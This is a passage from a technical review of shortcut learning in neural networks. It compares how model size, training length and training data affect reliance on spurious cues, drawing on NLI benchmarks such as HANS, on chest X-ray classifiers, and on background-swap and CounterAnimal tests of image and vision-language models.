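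Parameter count does not fully determine the ranking when other model families are included. ALBERT-base, with 11 million parameters, scored 66.6 per cent with the Hugging Face program, far above the BERT of the same size. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in all its layers, so its parameter count understates its computation. RoBERTa-base, which has nearly the same design as BERT-base but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 73.1 per cent.

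The scores near 50 per cent could come from following the overlap rule or from guessing. BERT-tiny follows the rule. Sanh and colleagues measured its accuracy at 99.8 per cent on the entailed half of HANS and 0.4 per cent on the other half. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report separate scores for each half for five sizes of BERT, on the third of HANS that tests word overlap. They tested each model after one pass through MNLI and again after six, and the figures are medians of six runs.

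| Accuracy (%) | Aligned, 1 pass | Conflicting, 1 pass | Aligned, 6 passes | Conflicting, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9 | 0.2 | 97.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT-mini | 95.1 | 3.8 | 63.7 | 35.3 |
| BERT-medium | 84.6 | 13.4 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT-base | 97.3 | 3.6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |

The changes Bandel and colleagues report for BERT-mini and BERT-medium make sense only if one pair of figures was swapped, so these two sizes should not be ranked against each other.

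After six passes, BERT-mini outputs "entailment" for about 64 per cent of the pairs where this is correct and 65 per cent of the pairs where it is wrong. The rates for BERT-base are 62 and 57 per cent. Both models have largely stopped following the overlap rule, but they have hardly learned to distinguish the two kinds of pair. BERT-large has learned to distinguish them, with rates of 83 and 32 per cent.

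Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the rule as aligned accuracy minus conflicting accuracy. The difference is similar for BERT-base (18.5 points) and BERT-large (14.6), but their average accuracies on this test are about 53 and 75 per cent. Longer training reduced shortcut use, as the paper concludes, but for the three middle sizes it mostly replaced the shortcut with something close to guessing. BERT-base can probably do better, since it reached 69 per cent on the whole of HANS in Bhargava and colleagues' own program.

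The claim that small models rely more on shortcuts fits BERT-tiny well. Between 11 and 110 million parameters, however, whether smaller models rely more on shortcuts depends on how long they are trained. After enough training, their remaining failures look more like inability than reliance on shortcuts.

Bandel and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in reading comprehension. They asked crowdworkers to reword questions so that nearly all their words also appeared in the passage, whether or not the passage answered them. The model had to decide whether each question was answerable. They tested three sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained model, after six passes through the training data.

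| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary test | Answerable (aligned) | Unanswerable (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) | 72.9 | 89.7 | 32.6 |
| ELECTRA-base (110 million) | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 |
| ELECTRA-large (355 million) | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 |

Aligned accuracy barely changes, so the larger models do not narrow the gap by getting worse at the easy questions. Some of the improvement on unanswerable questions must come from better reading in general, since ordinary accuracy also rises, by 18 points. But accuracy on the conflicting questions rises by 40 points. The test has only 365 questions, so small differences on it would mean little.

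Size helps less on PAWS, the paraphrase test with heavily overlapping sentences. Accuracy on its conflicting pairs rose from 10.6 per cent for ELECTRA-small to 35.1 for ELECTRA-base, but only to 42.0 for ELECTRA-large. RoBERTa-large was only 2 points better than RoBERTa-base. In Tu and colleagues' runs, RoBERTa-large was 3 points worse on PAWS as a whole, though its results varied widely between seeds. Tu and colleagues attribute the contrast with HANS to rare counterexamples in the training data, from which models can learn to handle HANS-like sentences but not the more complex ones in PAWS.

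A model may also score well on HANS and still be biased towards entailment. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which their models had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30 per cent of the content words. This reduces word overlap, so a model that relied on overlap should predict entailment less often. Instead, BERT-base's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions. RoBERTa-base, which does much better on HANS, rose by 12 points on entailments and fell by 8 on contradictions. Both models seem to default to entailment when the evidence is unclear.

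### Weak models as shortcut detectors

Many methods for training a model to avoid a shortcut require the engineer to know the shortcut in advance. Several groups have avoided this by letting a deliberately weak model find it. Sanh and colleagues first fine-tune BERT-tiny on MNLI and freeze it. They then train BERT-base in a *product of experts*, which adds the two models' logits before computing the loss:

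e = w + m

Here w is the weak model's logit for a class, m is the main model's, and training adjusts only m. After training, engineers use the main model alone.

The effect is easiest to follow with two classes and a single logit for the correct one. The size of the push that an example gives to m is

1 − σ(w + m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose the main model is undecided, so m = 0. The push is then 0.02 if the weak model is confidently right (w = 4), 0.5 if the weak model is also undecided (w = 0), and 0.98 if it is confidently wrong (w = −4). The main model therefore learns most from examples where the weak model's rule fails, and very little from those where the rule works.

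Sanh and colleagues examined the 1,000 training pairs that BERT-tiny misclassified with the most confidence. It had labelled 46 per cent of them as contradictions, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had labelled 51 per cent as entailments, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. BERT-tiny learned both shortcuts from the training data, without anyone specifying them.

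*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, also from 2020, uses a different kind of weak model as its detector, one with the same architecture as the main model. According to Sanh and colleagues, this detector is a full BERT-base that is weak because it was fine-tuned on only 2,000 MNLI pairs. The table compares BERT-base under plain training and with each detector.

| Accuracy of BERT-base (%) | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
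|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Detector: BERT-tiny, all the data | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| Detector: BERT-base, 2,000 pairs | 80.7 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

With BERT-tiny as the detector, accuracy rises by 30 points on the non-entailment half of HANS but falls by 17 on the entailment half. Overall accuracy rises from 62 to 69 per cent. Much of the change comes from the model answering "non-entailment" more often, and a smaller part comes from distinguishing the two classes better. Adding the ordinary loss back into training gives a compromise, with accuracy of 83.3 per cent on MNLI and 41.4 per cent on non-entailments.

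The full-size detector worked about as well as one with 4 million parameters, so the detector's weakness matters, whatever causes it. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, build the detector from the main model's own shallow representations instead of using a separate small network. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a pretrained ELECTRA as the detector and gives it only the hypothesis, so it can find only the shortcuts that the hypothesis contains.

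The strongest evidence that small models learn more than shortcuts comes from a failed experiment. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) chose small models that had at most half the parameters of the main model but performed well on their own. When they trained a small model first, froze it and then trained the main model alongside it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They attribute this to the small models having learned far more than the shortcut, so that training steered the main model away from sound methods as well as bad ones.

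Clark and colleagues got better results by training the two models together. The loss is the error of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the small model's own error, which encourages the small model to take over the patterns it can learn. Another constraint discourages the two models from using the same information. With a bag-of-words network as the small model, BERT-base improved from 61.0 to 64.4 per cent on HANS and from 75.6 to 77.6 on MNLI Hard, but lost 1 point on ordinary MNLI data. Clark and colleagues got no improvement when they used BERT's third or sixth layer as the small model, possibly because even its lower layers are too capable.

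Freezing a detector therefore works only if the detector has learned the shortcut and little else. BERT-tiny comes close, but it still gets 47 per cent on MNLI Hard, which contains only examples that a classifier relying on clues in the hypothesis got wrong. BERT-tiny must have learned something besides those clues, although part of this may be word overlap.

The detectors' success is better evidence about the order in which models learn. After one pass through MNLI, BERT-base follows the overlap rule almost as closely as BERT-tiny does. RoBERTa-base also starts out this way, classifying 9.7 per cent of the conflicting pairs correctly, but after six passes it reaches 76.8 per cent on those pairs and still gets 98.0 per cent of the aligned ones right. Larger models can therefore also learn the shortcut first, but BERT-tiny never stops relying on it. An engineer can produce a similar detector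 by stopping a larger model's training early.

### Comparing with large language models

These HANS experiments stop at 355 million parameters. Results from a model with many billions would not be directly comparable, because its training differs as well as its size. Fine-tuning on MNLI exposes BERT to the overlap rule. A large language model usually gets its task in a prompt, so a good HANS score might only show that it was never trained on MNLI's skewed examples. A prompt with worked examples can reintroduce the problem on a small scale if all its entailments have high overlap and none of its other pairs do, because the overlap rule then fits every example. A fair comparison would fine-tune both models on the same MNLI pairs, or give both the same prompt if the small one can follow it.

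A high score is also harder to interpret for a large model. McCoy and colleagues put HANS on GitHub in 2019 and printed its templates in their paper, so training text collected from the web may include both. A fair test would need new sentence patterns rather than new sentences built from the same templates, since training on such sentences was enough for BERT to do well on HANS.

HANS would also miss the use of background knowledge, a shortcut that large models are especially able to take. HANS sentences are about unnamed doctors, actors and lawyers, so memorised facts don't help to label them. Poliak and colleagues note that a classifier might use such knowledge to label a hypothesis. For example, a model that had memorised the fact in the MNLI hypothesis "Kyoto has a kabuki troupe and so does Osaka" could answer "entailment" whatever the premise was.

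*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison of model size. It tests three of Meta's general-purpose Llama language models after fine-tuning on data with a spurious cue at a ratio of 10 or 90 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses, while DPO and KTO train it on responses marked as better or worse. The results below are for one instruction-following task.

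| Accuracy (%) | Spurious ratio | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10% | 37.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| DPO | 90% | 35.8 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 33.8 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| KTO | 90% | 45.0 | 33.0 | 41.6 |

With the stronger cue, the largest model was best under DPO and worst under supervised fine-tuning, and the smallest was best under KTO. Under DPO, raising the ratio lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 4.2 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 1.6, although differences this small may be noise. The models' training data is closely comparable, but the smallest model is from a slightly later Llama release. These results do not extend the HANS results, because following instructions is a different task from judging entailment, but they are evidence against assuming that a larger model will always be more robust.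 On another of the instruction tasks, nearly all the scores were too close to zero to compare shortcut use. The exception was the smallest model, which reached 34.0 per cent with DPO at the 10 per cent ratio, while the other two scored 1.3 and 0.3.

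## Background and other shortcuts in small image classifiers

Image classifiers learn shortcuts from how people collect pictures, much as NLI models learn them from how crowdworkers write sentences. In medical imaging, the cue is often which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, an image network with about 8 million parameters, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

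### Pneumonia and the hospital

The data consisted of 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals typically use for people too ill to walk to the radiology department.

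In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, the hospital therefore predicts the label. Zech and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia, which is 0.5 for guessing. About 91 per cent of the pooled pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of those without pneumonia come from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information from the lungs.

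A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to do so identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It relied partly on the left and right markers on the X-rays.

| AUC of the pneumonia classifier | Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
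| Trained on NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Trained on both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it does about as well as a classifier trained on that hospital alone. Nearly all of the apparent gain must come from ranking one hospital's images above the other's. That ranking is useless in Indiana, where the score falls to 0.815. This is still the highest of the three Indiana scores, but the differences between them are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. The shortcut's main harm was to inflate the pooled test score, which would lead a new hospital to expect far too much of the classifier.

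Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by drawing new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and a fixed overall rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the classifier did about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on the pooled test but not in Indiana.

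COVID-19 classifiers also relied on cues about where an X-ray came from. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a second source. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* tried to remove these cues by reducing age differences between the patient groups, avoiding low-resolution copies and cropping the images to the lungs, but the networks still detected traces of the source. One suggested explanation is that a COVID ward may have its own X-ray machine, which would leave a signature throughout the image. Careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

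Shortcuts can also involve the object's own appearance. Many researchers have held that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture more than by shape. The usual test, which Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Accuracy*, shows a network an image such as a cat with an elephant's skin and records which animal it predicts. This forced choice can show which cue determines the prediction, but not how well the network would do without the other. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one cue at a time and found that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

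### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and used segmentation software to cut the objects out of the photographs. They then pasted each object onto a background from another picture. That picture came from the same class in one version of the test set and from a randomly chosen class in another. The *background gap* is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two versions.

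The same-class version controls for the rough edges and other damage left by cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2 per cent on the original pictures, 82.3 per cent with a same-class background and 76.3 per cent with a random one. The background gap is the 6-point difference between the last two scores. Comparing the random version with the originals would give 20 points, but about 14 of those come from the damage, since they are lost even when the new background fits the class.

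A supposedly neutral background does not avoid this problem. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-18 on another photograph collection. Its accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 75 per cent on white backgrounds and 46 per cent on textured ones. Using several backgrounds is safer, as in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), whose control images place objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds.

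Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on backgrounds, and these networks classified 40 to 50 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A network trained on ordinary pictures needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of such pictures. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's.

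Training on objects with random backgrounds greatly reduced reliance on the background without changing the network's size. Accuracy on the random-background test rose by 17.3 points but fell somewhat on the original pictures.

### Reliance on background by network size

Xiao and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes, all trained on ImageNet. Two of them, MobileNetV3-small and EfficientNet-B0, are compact, and MobileNetV3-small is intended for phones.

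| | Parameters (millions, approx.) | ImageNet (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small | 2.5 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 69 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |

The two smallest networks have the largest gaps. The most useful comparison is between EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 is smaller and its gap is twice as wide, but their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, so ImageNet accuracy cannot explain all of the difference. However, the two networks also have different designs, and Wide-ResNet-50x2 has a wider gap than the smaller ResNet-50.

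Training data had a larger effect on the gap than network size. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on only the nine classes, ShuffleNet, another compact design, had a gap of 17.3 points, 3 points wider than ResNet-50's 14.3. Their accuracies on the original pictures were similar, at 95.7 and 96.3 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap 8 points narrower than the one trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that training with finer categories narrowed the gap by about 2 points and that adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it, so most of the 8-point difference remains unexplained.

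The trend on this test disappears in models larger than ResNet-50. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports gaps of 5.2 points for ResNet-50, 5.4 for ViT-B/16 and 6.5 for ViT-L/16, all trained only on ImageNet. The last two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. ViT-L/16 has more than ten times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

A network can rely less on the background than another network does and still classify better from the background alone. Sehwag and colleagues covered the objects in ImageNet pictures with white patches and tested 32 networks on what remained. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3 each chose the right one of 1,000 categories for 0.9 per cent of pictures, and a very large network pretrained on about a billion images did so for 5.9 per cent. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent. The more accurate networks classified more pictures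 correctly from the background alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background changed. Accuracy predicts background-only scores better than size does, since EfficientNet-B1, with about 8 million parameters, scored 3.8 per cent and ResNet-101, with about 45 million, scored 1.6.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test built from photographs of 45 kinds of animal on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. It has 7,174 "easy" photographs with a common background for the animal and 5,926 "hard" ones with a less common background. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow in the easy group and on grass in the hard group. The table below covers networks trained only on ImageNet and groups those with similar accuracy on the easy photographs.

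| | Parameters (millions, approx.) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 18.3 |
| VGG-13 | 133 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 78.3 | 61.0 | 17.3 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 |
| ViT-L/32 | 306 | 81.2 | 67.5 | 13.7 |

Within the ResNet family, the drop shrinks steadily as the networks grow, from 18.3 to 13.6 points. When two networks have similar easy accuracy, however, the larger one's advantage is less than 2 points, even where it has over ten times as many parameters. ViT-L/32 does no better than ResNet-101, despite having nearly seven times as many parameters.

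On these tests, larger networks generally rely less on background, but mostly because they are better classifiers. Accuracy does not fully explain the results of the smallest networks on the swapped-background test, where EfficientNet-B0 and ShuffleNet do worse than ResNet-50 at nearly equal accuracy. Two comparisons are too few to show whether their size or their design is responsible. None of these networks were trained on data as skewed as Waterbirds, where experiments that vary only network size give more direct evidence of its effect.

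### CLIP on background tests

CLIP, an image-text model, can classify a picture without training on the task by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo", which is called *zero-shot* classification. On Xiao and colleagues' test, Li and colleagues measured a background gap of 3.7 points for OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image network and 4.5 for a version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 had a gap of 6.5 points and higher ImageNet accuracy than either, so higher accuracy does not explain CLIP's smaller gap.

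CLIP also does better on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent on land. Lee and Lee's plainly trained ResNet-18 fell from 94.4 to 33.8 per cent. But the ResNet was trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, and CLIP was not. The comparison shows the benefit of avoiding skewed training data, and CLIP's size may have contributed little.

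CLIP also did better than linear classifiers in *From What to How* (2025), which tested whether models could distinguish real examples of a class from pictures containing only a spurious cue. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. CLIP did worse with names that have two meanings, such as "crane", and with pictures that contain writing. Training on captions might be expected to produce these weaknesses, and a background test would miss them.

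The way engineers adapt a large model can cancel its advantage. Li and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 version of SWAG, a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Its background gap was 10.4 points when they trained only a new output layer on ImageNet and 4.4 when they fine-tuned the whole network. The same architecture trained on ImageNet alone had a gap of 5.4. Hesse and colleagues, who compared 326 image networks, also found that self-supervised models (pretrained without labels) focused less on the object than ordinary models did if only their output layer was trained on the task. Training a small classifier on top of a frozen large model is common and takes little compute, and these results suggest that the combination needs its own background test.

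### CounterAnimal and its critics

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs, to find the background shortcuts that CLIP learns. They argue that earlier tests targeted cues in ImageNet and could miss cues in the much larger web collections used to train CLIP. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION, on their photographs. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model's accuracy was highest and lowest, provided that the difference was over 5 percentage points. The model's accuracy on vultures was 87.8 per cent against the sky and 41.8 per cent in trees.

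Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network dropped by 16.5 points, from 73.1 to 56.6 per cent, while a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet dropped by 10.0, from 85.0 to 75.0. This reverses the ranking from the swapped-background test. But the photographs are in CounterAnimal because a CLIP model failed on them, and similarly trained models are likely to make the same mistakes. A test built from an ImageNet network's failures might favour CLIP. The results show that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but not which kind of model relies on background more overall.

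Wang and colleagues also compared CLIP models that differed in size and training data. DFN and DataComp are datasets strictly filtered for quality.

| Image network | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
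| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

Among networks trained on the same LAION data, the largest one's accuracy drops about half as much as the smallest one's. Wang and colleagues report that larger models keep an advantage even after adjustment for accuracy on the easy photographs. The advantage is small among the three models in the table that score about 85 per cent on those photographs. ViT-H/14 drops 1.8 points less than the much smaller ViT-B/16 trained on filtered data, and ViT-L/14, which is between them in size, drops slightly more than either. Filtering the data can make up for a large difference in size, since the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp drops less than ViT-bigG/14.

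Later work questions how much of the drop comes from the background. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to remove the background from CounterAnimal photographs, the drops of about 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. For example, a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched, so the bird's appearance changes along with the background. Pasting the same bird onto two backgrounds avoids this problem but creates artificial pictures. The drops in both CounterAnimal tables should therefore be treated as upper estimates of reliance on background.

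### Vision-language models that answer in words

Newer vision-language models connect an image network to a large language model and answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues tested two from 2023 on CounterAnimal, with a choice of 20 animal names. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0 per cent on the easy photographs to 39.7 per cent on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1 to 30.1 per cent. Both lost fewer percentage points than CLIP, but they were much less accurate to begin with. MiniGPT-4 lost 17 per cent of its accuracy on the easy photographs and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP with ViT-L/14. These results are weak evidence about current models, because both models are now old and did poorly even on the easy photographs.

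A classifier that relies on background gives an object the wrong name. More recent work looks at a different error, in which a model that describes pictures can report an object that is not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects such errors to objects and scenes that often occur together in the training pictures. It also points out that an overall hallucination score does not distinguish answers based on the object from answers based on its surroundings.

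*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark for these models and argues that Waterbirds and CelebA are poor guides to them. Shortcuts in those datasets come from a skewed training sample for one task, while a general model learns from varied data and has no fixed set of labels. Its shortcuts are harder to predict, so the benchmark covers many kinds. Neither work shows how these models compare with small classifiers. That would require testing both kinds of model on the same pictures with the same possible answers, and reporting their accuracy with and without the misleading cue.

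### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Most of these tests change one feature, but real pictures usually contain several that predict the label. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network has to distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car's category 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other.

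The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Each gap is the drop in accuracy from images in the same proportions as the training set to images where one or both cues conflict with the car. Group DRO needs labels for the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to images that a briefly trained network gets wrong.

| Accuracy lost (points) | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
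|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| *Just Train Twice*, after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| *Just Train Twice*, after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Fixing the background shortcut more than doubled the accuracy lost to a conflicting object, and fixing the object shortcut doubled the accuracy lost to a conflicting background. This is partly explained by the make-up of the training set, which has 8,000 images according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). About 400 of them have a conflicting background, and in about 380 of those the object still matches the car. Giving the 400 images extra weight discourages a network from using the background, but the network can still classify 95 per cent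 of them correctly from the object alone.

The results for *Just Train Twice* depend on which shortcut the first network learns. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background shortcut 82.6 per cent of the time and the object shortcut 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were 71 to 72 per cent. The network therefore detects mainly the background shortcut if training stops after one pass, and more of the object shortcut if it stops after two. This is a serious problem for methods that use a weak model to detect shortcuts, because the model may find only the shortcut that is easiest to learn at that point.

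*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model trained on edited examples that break some of its shortcuts. In this model, covering more shortcuts can lower accuracy on individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy, so a worse result on one group does not always mean a worse model. Group DRO shows a similar pattern on UrbanCars, where the accuracy drop when both cues conflict becomes smaller even when only one shortcut has labels. Other methods do not offer this protection. CutMix, which trains on images containing patches from other images, reduced the drop from a conflicting object to 4.8 points but increased the drop from a conflicting background to 45.0 and the drop from both to 86.5.

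Li and colleagues' method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It trains a separate output layer for each kind of edited image and combines the layers' outputs according to the kind of change it detects. Engineers have to know the kinds of shortcut in advance, but they don't need a label for each image.

On ImageNet, the evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to any picture makes networks more likely to predict "carton". Training against texture shortcuts increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for real cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has about 50 validation pictures per category, so the increase amounts to about three pictures.

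The apparent effect of model size depends on which shortcut is tested. The watermark lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 26.7 points and ViT-L/16's by only 6.2, but ResNet-50 has the slightly smaller gap on the swapped-background test. An experimenter who tested only watermarks would conclude that the smaller network relies on shortcuts about four times as much, and would miss that it has no disadvantage on backgrounds.

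## Whether small size is the cause

On most of the tests so far, the smallest models relied on shortcuts more than larger ones did. The usual explanation is capacity, and the argument has three steps:

1. Shortcut features are easier to learn than the features that define the task.
2. A small network has room for fewer features.
3. A small network therefore keeps the shortcut and drops the rest.

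If small size causes shortcut learning, enlarging a network should reduce its reliance on shortcuts even when nothing else about its training changes. In such experiments, reliance has fallen, stayed the same or risen, depending on pretraining and the training objective.

### Ease of learning

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave "easier" an exact meaning in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building datasets from features of known complexity. They define a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each example has 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example.

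The networks used only the first number. When Shah and colleagues shuffled it among the examples, which breaks its link with the label, performance fell to chance. Shuffling the other 49 together did not change the networks' performance or their confidence. Researchers call this preference for simple features *simplicity bias*.

Shah and colleagues found the same preference in four standard networks, including MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. Each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, and the networks used only the digit. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the cars and trucks when it had no digits to use.

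Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more reliable. In another dataset, the simple feature alone could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, about as much as the background does in the Waterbirds training set, while each complex feature alone could give 100 per cent. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of the test examples right.

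These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias have used semi-synthetic data because features are hard to define in real images. The bias may also be weaker when the simple feature predicts the label for only part of the data. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple features predicted the label only within certain subgroups, and the networks also used complex features.

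*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses a different definition of simplicity, which works for real photographs. A feature is simpler when its variation is more concentrated in a few directions, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. The background behind a boat is simple in this sense because its pixels tend to change together. Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread this variation more evenly, and a regression model then relied on the background less. The claim that shortcuts are easier to learn therefore has reasonable support, although a spurious feature need not be simple.

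### Room for more features

The claim that small networks lack the capacity to learn complex features has much less support. In one experiment, networks did not use the complex features in the data while a simple one was available. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

Widening the networks made no difference. With the 95 per cent feature present, networks with 100, 200 and 300 units per layer all did not use the complex features, and neither did a network with 2,000 units trained on a dataset with one fully reliable simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, training makes the weights on the simple feature larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. This holds even for networks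 with far more parameters than the task needs.

A network pretrained on ImageNet already contains the features needed to classify Waterbirds images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that fine-tuning such a network on Waterbirds and then retraining only its output layer on group-balanced images gave 93.1 per cent worst-group accuracy. Skipping the fine-tuning, so that only the output layer was trained on Waterbirds, still gave 88.7 per cent. The main problem under plain training is therefore how heavily the output layer weights the background.

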